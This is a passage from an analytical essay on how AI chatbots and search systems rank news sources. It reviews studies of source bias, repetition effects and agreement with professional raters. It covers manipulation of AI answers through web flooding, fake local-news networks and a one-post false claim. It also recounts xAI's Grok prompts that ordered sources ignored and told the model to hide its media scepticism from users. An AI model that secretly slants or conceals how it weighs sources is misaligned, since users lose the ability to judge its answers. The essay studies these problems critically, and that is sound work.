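Repetition could reverse the models' ranking of sources. When one government table conflicted with two identical tables from different social media users, every model shifted to the social media version, by 34 points on average. The shift was only 6 points when a single table named both users as its sources, although just as many people vouched for the claim. It was 30 points when the same user's table appeared twice, although the second copy added no new source. The models responded mostly to the repeated text and much less to the number of people vouching for it.

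Hearing a statement twice makes it seem truer to people too. But an AI search system may read many pages at once, and many web pages copy one another. If three news aggregators reprinted a newspaper's story, "Council backs incinerator", the system would find four pages supporting the story and one set of minutes contradicting it. Someone could arrange this on purpose, but ordinary syndication might have the same effect.

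Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Training worked better. The team trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and combined this with an instruction to consider credibility. In contests between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, while the model's preference for government, which repetition had easily outweighed, rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. But in contests between government and no source, the preference for government fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. The method therefore weakened some of the judgement it was meant to protect, and the team tested it on only one small model.

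These models had to answer with a single letter or number, without reasoning first. A newer system that reasons about the evidence before answering might well detect that two tables are copies.

### The same story under another name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers using real sources. Each model saw two news stories with the same meaning but different outlet labels, and was asked which met higher journalistic standards. Similar tests covered academic journals and online shops. A model that judged only the content would have chosen each source about half the time. The larger models' choices were far from this even split, especially for news, while the smaller models' choices were closer to it. Models with strong preferences also tended to rank the sources similarly, even when different companies had built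 the models.

The researchers also asked the models directly which sources they considered better. The match between these answers and the models' choices varied widely. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, seemed to favour sources with fewer followers on X when asked, but gave more weight to larger followings when it chose between stories. In 38 of 195 comparisons in *Whose Facts Win?*, models likewise significantly preferred one source when asked and the other in practice. A chatbot's answer about how reliable a source is may therefore not match how it treats that source when it writes about the news.

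Some of the preferences are sensible. The models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. They chose the electronics chain Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. A model that simply favoured famous names would not have shown these differences. The effect was weaker for news outlets, which Khan and colleagues attributed to the outlets covering many subjects.

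Other preferences are harder to defend. Models treated a source differently when its age was given as "established in" a certain year rather than as the equivalent number of "years old". GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53% of the time when it was identified by its X handle.

The most realistic experiment used AllSides, a website that sets left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event side by side. For each of 3,855 events, the model read one article of each kind and chose one. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles. Models chose right-leaning articles less often even with the names hidden, and showing the names widened the gap. But models would still select a right-leaning article when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist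 outlet, so much of the disadvantage came from the outlet's name. The smaller models again showed weaker preferences.

Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Yet models can follow instructions about what to value. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price in choosing among Amazon sellers, it chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. It seems easier to give a model a new consideration than to make it drop an old one. This is a problem for middleware, because a service run by librarians could probably get an assistant to give official records more weight, but might not get it to ignore a familiar name such as the *New York Times*. The service could hide the names from the model, but that would also remove any useful information they carried.

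Khan and colleagues could not establish where the preferences come from. They searched ten collections of training text for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". The models ranked Fox News low and CNN and the BBC high, even though Fox News appeared near the phrase more often, so the number of mentions doesn't explain the ranking. Two models built on the same Llama model but trained further in different ways had markedly different preferences. This suggests that an AI company can change its system's source preferences, intentionally or not.

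Preferring some sources to others is not necessarily a mistake. If one newspaper is right nine times out of ten and another six times out of ten, a reader who ignores which paper made a claim is ignoring evidence about whether it is true. Preferences become a problem when they don't match the sources' records of accuracy.

### Comparing models with professional raters

Researchers usually check models' reliability judgements by comparing them with those of news raters, organisations that score outlets for reliability. They most often use NewsGuard, a company, and Media Bias/Fact Check, a website. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, NewsGuard applies nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and separates news from opinion, and classes any site scoring below 60 out of 100 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check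 grades factual reporting on a ten-point scale.

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023, later updated to cover nine models from 2024) tested how models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rated the credibility of 7,523 news websites from 0 to 1, given only their web addresses. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to decline to rate an outlet they had no information about, rather than guess. Five of the nine mistook the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has the same initials.

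All nine models rated 3,077 of the sites. On these, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.79, where 1 means they put the sites in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The average correlation between a model and human experts was 0.50. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, two models would agree on which of two random outlets is more credible about 80% of the time. A model and the experts would agree about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

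The gap between those correlations suggests that the models' errors may be correlated. If two models agreed with each other only because each agreed with the experts, their ratings would correlate at about 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.25. The actual figure is more than three times as high, so the models must share a great deal that the experts don't. Yang and Menczer suspect that this overlap comes from training on much of the same text. Some of what the models share may be knowledge that the experts lack, but some may be error.

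Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the text of 2,286 outlets' homepages and asked them to classify each outlet as reliable or unreliable. The models identified between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They were worse at recognising the outlets it considers reliable. GPT-4o mini labelled 32% of these unreliable, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick labelled 35% unreliable.

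About half the outlets in that test were unreliable, which makes the models look more accurate than they would if unreliable outlets were rarer. Suppose a system screens 1,000 reliable outlets and 100 unreliable ones. If it rejected reliable outlets at GPT-4o mini's rate, it would reject 320 of them. If it rejected unreliable outlets at the best rate any model achieved, it would reject 97. More than three-quarters of the outlets it rejected would be reliable. The system would look accurate because the public would see few falsehoods from notorious sites, but several hundred reliable outlets would have lost their readers.

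The models seemed to rely heavily on reputation. On a common accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 0.86 when it could read the homepage and 0.78 when it saw only the web address. GPT-4o mini got 0.79 and 0.77, so reading the page made almost no difference. Loru and colleagues call the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces checking. That may be too harsh for famous outlets, whose reputations can reflect decades of checking by others. But reputation doesn't help a model judge an outlet that has none, such as the residents' campaign.

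Williams's defence of language models requires them to do better than the alternative, which is often an ordinary person. Loru and colleagues had 50 Italian volunteers judge news sites by the same step-by-step procedure that a set of Gemini agents followed. On the 27 sites that both groups assessed, the volunteers' verdicts bore no real relation to NewsGuard's. The volunteers focused more on tone and writing style, whereas the agents looked at who owned the site, as professional fact-checkers do. The agents caught every unreliable site, but they also rejected 77% of the sites that the volunteers thought reliable. Rejecting so many sites makes it easier to catch the unreliable ones, so this is rather weak evidence that the agents are better judges.

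### Which way the errors lean

Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating from each model's rating for 2,683 outlets with a known political audience in the United States. Relative to the experts, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning outlets significantly more favorably than right-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues similarly found that, among outlets NewsGuard considers reliable, the models they tested wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that training text often combines extreme right-wing language with misinformation, and that models apply this association to legitimate conservative journalism.

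A short instruction can change the models' political lean. When Yang and Menczer told the nine models to identify as Republicans, all of them favoured right-leaning outlets. When told to identify as Independents, the models gave ratings closer to the experts' than their default ratings were. A company could add a sentence like this to its system's hidden instructions without readers knowing, and if a system remembers its users' politics, its ratings might shift in the same way.

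Another explanation for the lean is that models copy experts, and that experts are closer to the left. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, tested three models on 27 American and 20 German outlets, and compared the ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check and of the public, divided by political allegiance. These are the correlations for the credibility of the American outlets:

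| | Expert raters | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Expert raters | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models' ratings were far closer to the experts' than to those of any section of the public. The experts' ranking correlated negatively with the Republicans', although the researchers did not consider this statistically significant with so few outlets. A model that reproduced the expert ratings perfectly would therefore seem biased to many Republicans. In Germany, the expert ratings correlated at 0.86 with those of people who agree with the mainstream media and at −0.08 with those of people who reject it.

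Wenzel Neves and colleagues conclude that the models' apparent lean may come from their closeness to experts. This can explain why models agree more with Democrats than with Republicans, but it can't explain the other two studies, which found a lean relative to the experts themselves. If professional raters are already too hard on conservative outlets, the models in those two studies were even harder on them.

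Correlations above 0.8 also look much better than the 0.50 in the larger study, but these 47 outlets were well known enough for pollsters to ask the public about them, so the models had more information about them. The models may also have seen the expert ratings in training. GPT-OSS sometimes named Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides when explaining its ratings, and Wenzel Neves and colleagues think that two of the three models had met the expert ratings in training. If so, the high correlations partly reflect recall of those ratings. A handful of news raters would also have more influence than their readership suggests, because AI systems pass on their verdicts without naming them.

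### How far the raters agree

All these tests treat the professional raters as the standard of truth. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser et al., 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found pairwise correlations from 0.32 to 0.86. It calls this substantial agreement, and the raters do agree at the extremes. For example, all those that scored the *New York Times* put it well above Breitbart, a hard-right news site.

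Credibility raters disagree about sources in the middle of the range. On a scale from 0 to 1, the progressive site Common Dreams got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check, 0.60 from the rating company Ad Fontes Media and 0.03 from a group of professional fact-checkers. The same fact-checkers gave the *Chicago Tribune* 0.58, while NewsGuard gave it 0.92. Whether an AI system made a mistake by citing Common Dreams would depend on which rater was used as the standard.

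Lin and colleagues combined the ratings into the 11,520 website scores that Xu and colleagues used to study Google's AI Overviews. Yang and Menczer used the same scores as their expert ratings. Two of the seven researchers who compiled the scores worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, so employees of the largest ranker helped create scores that others now use to evaluate it. That doesn't make the scores wrong, and the method is public.

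A bigger difficulty is the lack of ratings for little-known sites. The fact-checkers had rated only 60 websites and Media Bias/Fact Check 3,216, so the team estimated the missing ratings statistically before combining them. The team left out NewsGuard's ratings of 8,178 sites because NewsGuard doesn't allow anyone to publish combined scores that include them. Even if none of the other lists had overlapped, they would have covered fewer than 9,800 sites, so the published scores of at least 1,800 others must rest largely on estimates. The models also tend to have little information about these sites.

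Disagreement among raters limits how high any model can score. Suppose two raters correlate at 0.70 and make independent mistakes. Each then correlates at about 0.84 with true reliability, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.70. Even a perfect judge would therefore score only 0.84 against either rater, and a model that scores 0.50 would correlate at about 0.60 with true reliability. Rater error thus explains some of the gap between models and experts, but not most of it.

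The calculation fails if the raters share a bias because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, averaging removes the quirks of individual raters but keeps any bias common to them all. Six raters who all valued a visible corrections policy would agree that a campaign group without one was unreliable, even if everything it had published about the incinerator was true. The same doubt applies to agreement among experts as well as among models.

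A score for a whole outlet is also only a rough guide to whether a single claim is accurate. Low-rated sites often reprint accurate Associated Press reports, and highly rated newspapers sometimes get things wrong. The resident needs to know whether one headline is true, and the newspaper's average record is only partial evidence of that.

### Answers from current products

The newest models in the studies above came out in 2025, and many were small, cheap versions. Most had no access to the web. The tests of products that people now use cover the products' answers but not their credibility ratings.

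*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes an experiment that the American public broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral, and the other assumed that the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. They put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

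On average, the chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. All six pointed out that Ukraine had not bombed the monastery. NPR also compared them with search engines, counting only the worst failures, and found that the chatbots failed less often. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically.

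The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries corrected most of the false stories, Bing's failed to correct most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

This is the best recent evidence for Williams's side because it compares AI with something people would otherwise use. The chatbots also sometimes judged sources openly. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

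Still, the comparison is a little generous to chatbots. A chatbot answer can pass even if it raises doubts only near the end, just as a page of links can pass if one relevant result doesn't repeat the falsehood. Meta AI, for example, told a user that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. The magazine had not, and the answer raised a doubt about the claim only in its sixth paragraph. NPR did not count such answers as corrections, but it also did not place them in the stricter category of failure.

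Google was among the companies that objected, saying that many of the answers marked as failures gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. With only 30 questions, a 75% success rate has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, so small differences between chatbots may be due to chance. NewsGuard also chose the false stories and wrote the fact-checks used as the answer key. A chatbot with web access may find similar articles, in which case the test partly measures whether someone has already fact-checked the story.

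NPR cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, recorded 39 major errors by chatbots in the first five months of a trial. Some of the chatbots gave corrected answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. Professional fact-checkers respond to international propaganda within days, but probably nobody will check local news, such as a headline about a town's incinerator.

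Sources still affected the answers in these newer systems. State-aligned sites appeared more often in answers where Anthropic's Claude failed to correct a false story than in those where it succeeded. The sites may have misled the model, or the web may have offered little else on some stories. A study in *Nature* that NPR describes found that models spoke more favourably of China's government when researchers asked in Chinese rather than English.

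Performance seems to change quickly, though comparisons between years are rough. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard found chatbots spreading false information twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier. Over that year, their makers had connected them to the web and made them less likely to decline to answer. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Perplexity went from correcting every false claim to repeating almost half of them, while ChatGPT repeated 40% and Claude repeated the fewest, at 10%. The 2026 tests used different questions and sometimes different definitions of failure, so they can't show exactly how much the products have improved.

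Lin and Blachez (August 2026) reported in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to correct pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often refused to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive. A single failure rate does not distinguish these refusals, which leave readers uninformed, from repeated falsehoods, which misinform them.

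### A test that doesn't depend on raters

Researchers could avoid the argument about raters by collecting cases in which sources contradicted each other and later evidence, such as a court ruling, an inspection or a published record, showed which was right. Local disputes would be especially useful, because models have probably not learned the outcome and fact-checkers have probably not written about it. The pages shown to the models would have to date from before the outcome was known.

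One test would have current AI search systems answer each question three times, with the sources' names shown, hidden and swapped. The systems' source preferences would be informative if accuracy rose when the names were visible, and unhelpful or harmful if it stayed the same or fell. Repeating the test with extra copies of the page that gives the wrong answer would show whether newer systems still mistake repetition for confirmation.

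Average accuracy would not be enough to show whether a system's judgements track reliability. Suppose officials turned out to be right in 150 of 200 disputes between a public body and local residents. A system that always believed the officials would score 75%, but it would be wrong in all 50 cases where the residents were right. Researchers would have to report those cases separately, because they are the ones, like Flint, in which people most need to be taken seriously.

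## Who can change the rankings

The company that runs an AI system can change the system's source rankings in an afternoon. Governments can press the company to do so, publishers can withhold their pages, and anyone with a website can try to get it into the system's answers. Bracha wanted someone to inspect how search companies rank, but an inspector who looked only inside an AI company would miss much of this outside influence.

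### Developers

An AI company can change how its model ranks sources most quickly through the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each user's question. In February 2025, the system prompt for xAI's Grok included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, an X user known as Wyatt Walls revealed this by posting screenshots. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He blamed an unnamed employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't asked anyone for confirmation, and said Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users complained.

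Babuschkin thought the system had worked because xAI let users read the prompt. That is partly fair, since a company that hid its prompt might have kept the instruction for much longer. But by his own account, one employee had been able to remove a whole class of sources from everyone's answers, and people outside the company reported the problem. The instruction also excluded sources for reaching a particular conclusion, regardless of their reliability.

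In May 2025, after another change that xAI called unauthorised, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. The company then promised to publish its system prompts. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* noted that Anthropic was one of the few other large AI companies that published theirs.

The next change was company policy. xAI added several lines to Grok's published prompt on the evening of Sunday 6 July, The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. For questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, Grok was to look for sources representing all parties and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The next sentence was "No need to repeat this to the user." A person reading Grok's answers would therefore probably not learn that it was discounting the media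 unless they looked up the prompt.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, says it was unclear whether Musk was responsible for the new instructions. He had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and had announced an improved version two days before the instructions appeared. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok was calling itself MechaHitler by Tuesday, and that xAI withdrew the instruction about politically incorrect claims. On 11 July the company told Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and four days later it restored an earlier prompt.

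The New York Times could measure the effect because xAI had published the old prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of the prompts. When they asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the May version. Under the 6 July version, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Grok's business version, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. This suggests that a few lines of text, which cost xAI almost nothing, caused most of the political slant.

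However, published prompts can be incomplete. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison studied Grok's public prompt and reasonably guessed that it contained the cause of the MechaHitler episode. xAI later blamed different lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out that this line did not appear in any prompt xAI had published.

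Some preferences have no written instruction behind them. Willison found that Grok 4, released that same week, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question, such as one about Israel and Palestine. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, the official system prompt did not tell it to. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for its maker's. The company added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. Users could notice the searches because Grok displayed them. If the model had learned in training to agree with Musk without looking up his posts, users would have seen no such searches.

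Khan and colleagues' comparison of two Llama-based models suggests that training can also change source preferences. Training costs far more than editing a prompt, but AI companies train their models anyway, so adding a new preference may cost little extra.

### Governments

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after the MechaHitler episode, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order that sets two conditions for the AI models federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful, to prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. If a company breaks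 these terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the system.

The order's description of ideology is more contentious than its call for truthful models, to which few people would object. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies, and counts the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. A purchasing officer might therefore consider a model biased for giving weight to academic research on those subjects, while a sociologist might consider the same model well informed. The Brennan Center (2025), an American legal institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

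The administration argues that it is choosing what to buy, as any customer may. The order says that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold in the private market. But Trump went further when he signed it, encouraging all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A company that sells the same model to agencies and the public might well adjust it for both.

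The rules that followed were milder than the speech. In December, Russell Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) directed agencies to put the two principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for the system prompt, particularly any instructions for handling reliable information that is contradictory. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office, which Vought directs, extends it. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's analysis, calls the guidance relatively limited because it bars no particular model. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter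 No. AL-2026-05* (2026) made the terms mandatory across the department.

Under the disclosure rule, a vendor can satisfy the neutrality condition by revealing its system prompt, so a published instruction to ignore Trump's critics might pass. The instruction would presumably still fail the truth-seeking test, but only if somebody enforced that test.

Merve Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, doubts that anybody will enforce the White House order on biased AI. Vendors can evaluate their own models, existing contracts need to change only "to the extent practicable", and complaints about biased answers usually go to the vendor. Hickok's organisation had joined a coalition arguing that Grok broke the order, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a military platform open to more than three million people. Hickok is therefore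 a party to the dispute, but the contract terms in the article support the wider point that money is not the main source of pressure on vendors. xAI was charging each agency 42 cents over 18 months, and OpenAI was charging one dollar. A company stands to lose access to millions of government users and the goodwill of an administration that can affect it in other ways.

Other governments have dealt with Grok more directly. Hickok mentions an investigation in Europe and Grok's removal from the market in parts of Asia, although the complaints went well beyond political bias.

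Informal pressure is much harder to trace than formal measures of this kind, because a company that retrained its model to avoid a dispute would have no reason to announce it.

Governments that control their own press can also change the rankings without contacting the AI company. They can fill the web with friendly coverage and censor rivals to reduce unfriendly text. An article in Lawfare argues that state-backed outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media and optimise their pages for search engines, often to get their claims into AI models. In the *Nature* study that NPR described, models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. We would expect this if state media had shaped the Chinese text in their training data, but it isn't conclusive, because people who write in Chinese and in English may differ for other reasons.

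The state already pays for these outlets, so the additional cost is low. Outsiders can read the outlets but can rarely tell how much of their output a model was trained on. Hickok notes that OpenAI describes GPT-5's training data only as "diverse datasets" from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers.

### Publishers

Publishers can influence AI answers by refusing to appear in them. They usually do this with a public file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers a website does not want. The file is only a request, and the BBC's experience in IPPR's sample shows that its effect depends heavily on how each company responds.

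The BBC asks AI companies' crawlers to stay away. IPPR says that ChatGPT appears to respect this, which explains why the BBC was missing from its answers. It was also missing from Gemini, and Tobitt notes that publishers can opt out of Gemini without losing their place in ordinary Google results. In January 2026, they could not opt out of AI Overviews without affecting those results, and the BBC was the most-cited news source there. It also came first on Perplexity, even though it blocks Perplexity's crawler and had threatened to sue the company. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure firm, has accused Perplexity of using disguised crawlers. Perplexity replies that it respects robots.txt and that outside firms do some of its crawling, under agreements it has since tightened.

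A publisher can withdraw from a ranking only as far as the ranker allows. The BBC's refusal removed it from two AI systems but left it the top source in two others. In January 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed that publishers should be able to opt out of Google's AI Overviews as well, and Google said it was exploring ways to let them. This would be fairer to the BBC, but if the BBC opted out, people who read Overviews would lose the source Google cited most.

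Instead of blocking AI companies, a publisher can license its journalism to them, and such deals appear to increase citations. OpenAI pays the Guardian for the use of its journalism in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of IPPR's test responses, more than any other outlet. Reuters and the Financial Times, which are also OpenAI partners, were in the top four. In Yang's data, Reuters and another partner, the Associated Press, together received about 35% of the OpenAI models' news citations.

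Gemini's results complicate the link between licensing and citations. Gemini cited the Guardian in 53% of its answers and gave it a larger share of its news links than ChatGPT did, although neither IPPR nor Tobitt mentions a deal between the Guardian and Google. The Independent also reached ChatGPT's top four, and neither source mentions a deal there. Perhaps licensing matters mostly because it keeps a large outlet available while rivals such as the BBC withdraw. A better test would compare an outlet's share of citations before and after it signed a deal, both on the assistant covered by the deal and on another one. If the share rose equally on both, the deal probably had little to do with it.

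Small publishers may suffer even if deals buy only access. IPPR expects AI companies to sign fewer deals with them. A local newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in the hope of payment might disappear from AI answers, while the incinerator developer's press release stayed available.

Publishers could shift rankings across the whole web by blocking AI crawlers. *Synthetic Sources?* cites 2025 research finding that reputable news sites disallow these crawlers more often than sites containing misinformation do. Suppose 100 reliable sites and 20 unreliable ones cover a topic, so 17% are unreliable. If 60% of the reliable sites and 10% of the unreliable ones block a crawler, 40 and 18 remain, and the unreliable share rises to 31%, even if no site becomes more persuasive and the AI company changes nothing. A careful ranker could still choose the 40 reliable sites, but it would have less to check the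 other 18 against.

Machine-written pages may fill part of the gap, because they cost very little to produce and their owners usually want AI systems to read them. Allaham and Diakopoulos used a detection tool to check the pages cited by the four AI search systems they studied, and it classed about 16% of them as AI-generated. The detector can make mistakes, a page written by AI can be accurate, and the study did not test whether blocking led the systems to cite these pages.

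### Outside influencers

Advertisers have always tried to rise in search results, and some now write for AI systems. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention brands that publish AI-generated lists of the "best" products and put themselves first. Gadget Review's *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* describes a journalist who got a false claim into Google's AI search features within 24 hours with just one blog post, in which he said he was a champion hot-dog eater. This was easy because presumably no other page discussed his eating. Many commercial and local questions are nearly as easy to manipulate, because only people with a stake in the answer have written about them.

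Political groups present campaign material as local news to look disinterested. In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of how seven chatbots treated twelve such sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers to election questions cited at least one of these sites. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. Thirteen answers (7.7%) named a partisan site and no other source in their text.

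ChatGPT did worst, at 70.8%, and Grok best, at 29.2%. These percentages fit 17 of 24 answers for ChatGPT and seven of 24 for Grok, a sample too small for the order of the chatbots in between to mean much. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. This gap doesn't necessarily reflect a preference in the models, because the progressive networks had published much more often, according to NewsGuard.

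The headline figure probably overstates how often chatbots cite these sites when voters ask about elections in general, because NewsGuard chose questions involving them. NewsGuard also sells a remedy, a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and nobody else has repeated the audit. The audit's most useful finding, the near-total lack of disclosure, depends less on the choice of questions. In Alaska, for instance, American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned One Nation was behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a real local newspaper, had to explain that it was not connected to The Alaska Independent. A reader who saw only the names in a chatbot's answer could hardly have told them apart.

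A separate NPR investigation found much the same thing in October. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published 16 stories, all about McCann. The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a close race. The ten belong to a group of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight identified. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that 19 of ChatGPT's responses, about half, cited the ten-site network or its companion sites.

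NPR could not find out who ran the sites. The House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement, and one candidate the sites promoted said she did not know who was behind them. Huo reports that Google's products did not promote the sites. Outsiders can therefore write whatever they like, but whether it works still depends heavily on the ranker.

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots on a large scale is Russian. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots were repeating false claims from a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard believed that the network aimed to influence chatbots rather than persuade people directly. In 2024, NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots on false stories from 167 websites that posed as local news outlets and served Russian interests, and found that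 a third of the responses repeated the false stories.

Other researchers doubt that flooding the web works as well as this suggests. A preliminary academic audit concluded that the main risk may be less foreign manipulation than the uneven quality of information online. On this account, a chatbot cites a Pravda page when few reliable sources have covered a question, and would do so even if the network had published one page instead of a thousand. Reliable sources tend to publish little about the kind of false stories NewsGuard asked about, so a high failure rate fits either explanation.

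To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to test whether the number of Pravda pages affects answers on subjects that reliable outlets have covered well. Laboratory models gave more weight to a claim when its text appeared twice, so flooding could work in principle. But the evidence from real products seems to favour the sceptics, particularly Wack's finding that chatbots do worse when reliable sources are scarce. If the sceptics are right, publishing reliable articles on neglected subjects would help more than looking for propagandists.

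The sceptical account is less reassuring than it sounds, because propagandists can look for subjects that no reliable source has covered. The people behind the Kalamazoo Beacon seem to have found one in the policy details of a single congressional race.

### Who would escape notice longest

| | Means | Cost | Visibility to outsiders | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | System prompts and training | Almost nothing for a prompt, more for training | Some prompts are public, but training is mostly hidden | In 2025 xAI's prompt told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump |
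| Governments | Purchasing rules, pressure and state media | Low for a state that already buys AI or runs media | Rules are public, but informal pressure is mostly hidden | The US order of July 2025 on "woke AI" |
| Publishers | Blocking and licensing | Lost visibility, or the effort of negotiating | Blocks are public, but a deal's effect on ranking is not | The BBC's absence from ChatGPT and Gemini |
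| Outside influencers | Web pages written for AI systems | From one blog post to a network of sites | Pages are public, but owners are often hidden | ChatGPT's use of the Kalamazoo Beacon |

Outsiders would probably take longest to detect a developer's influence if it came through training rather than a prompt. A user can post a screenshot of a prompt, and a reporter can count the stories on a fake newspaper's website. A preference learned in training appears only as a pattern across many answers, and outsiders can show that it is new only if someone asked the older model the same questions while it was still available. Even then, the company could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had improved the model's judgement. The change would look the same from outside if the company had retrained the model to please a government or a business partner.

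## What search engines did with the power to rank

Google has been changing its rankings out of public view for more than twenty years. When Goldman complained in 2007 that critics had little evidence of abuse, few courts or regulators had looked closely at how a search engine ranked websites. Several have done so since, and their findings help test Volokh and Falk's prediction that users would leave a search engine whose results became unreliable.

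### Links as votes

Search engines in the mid-1990s ranked pages largely by the words on them, so a site could rise by repeating popular words. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page (1998), proposed a different method, PageRank, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. It treats a link from one page to another rather like a citation in an academic paper. A link is worth more if it comes from a page with a high score, and less if that page links to many others.

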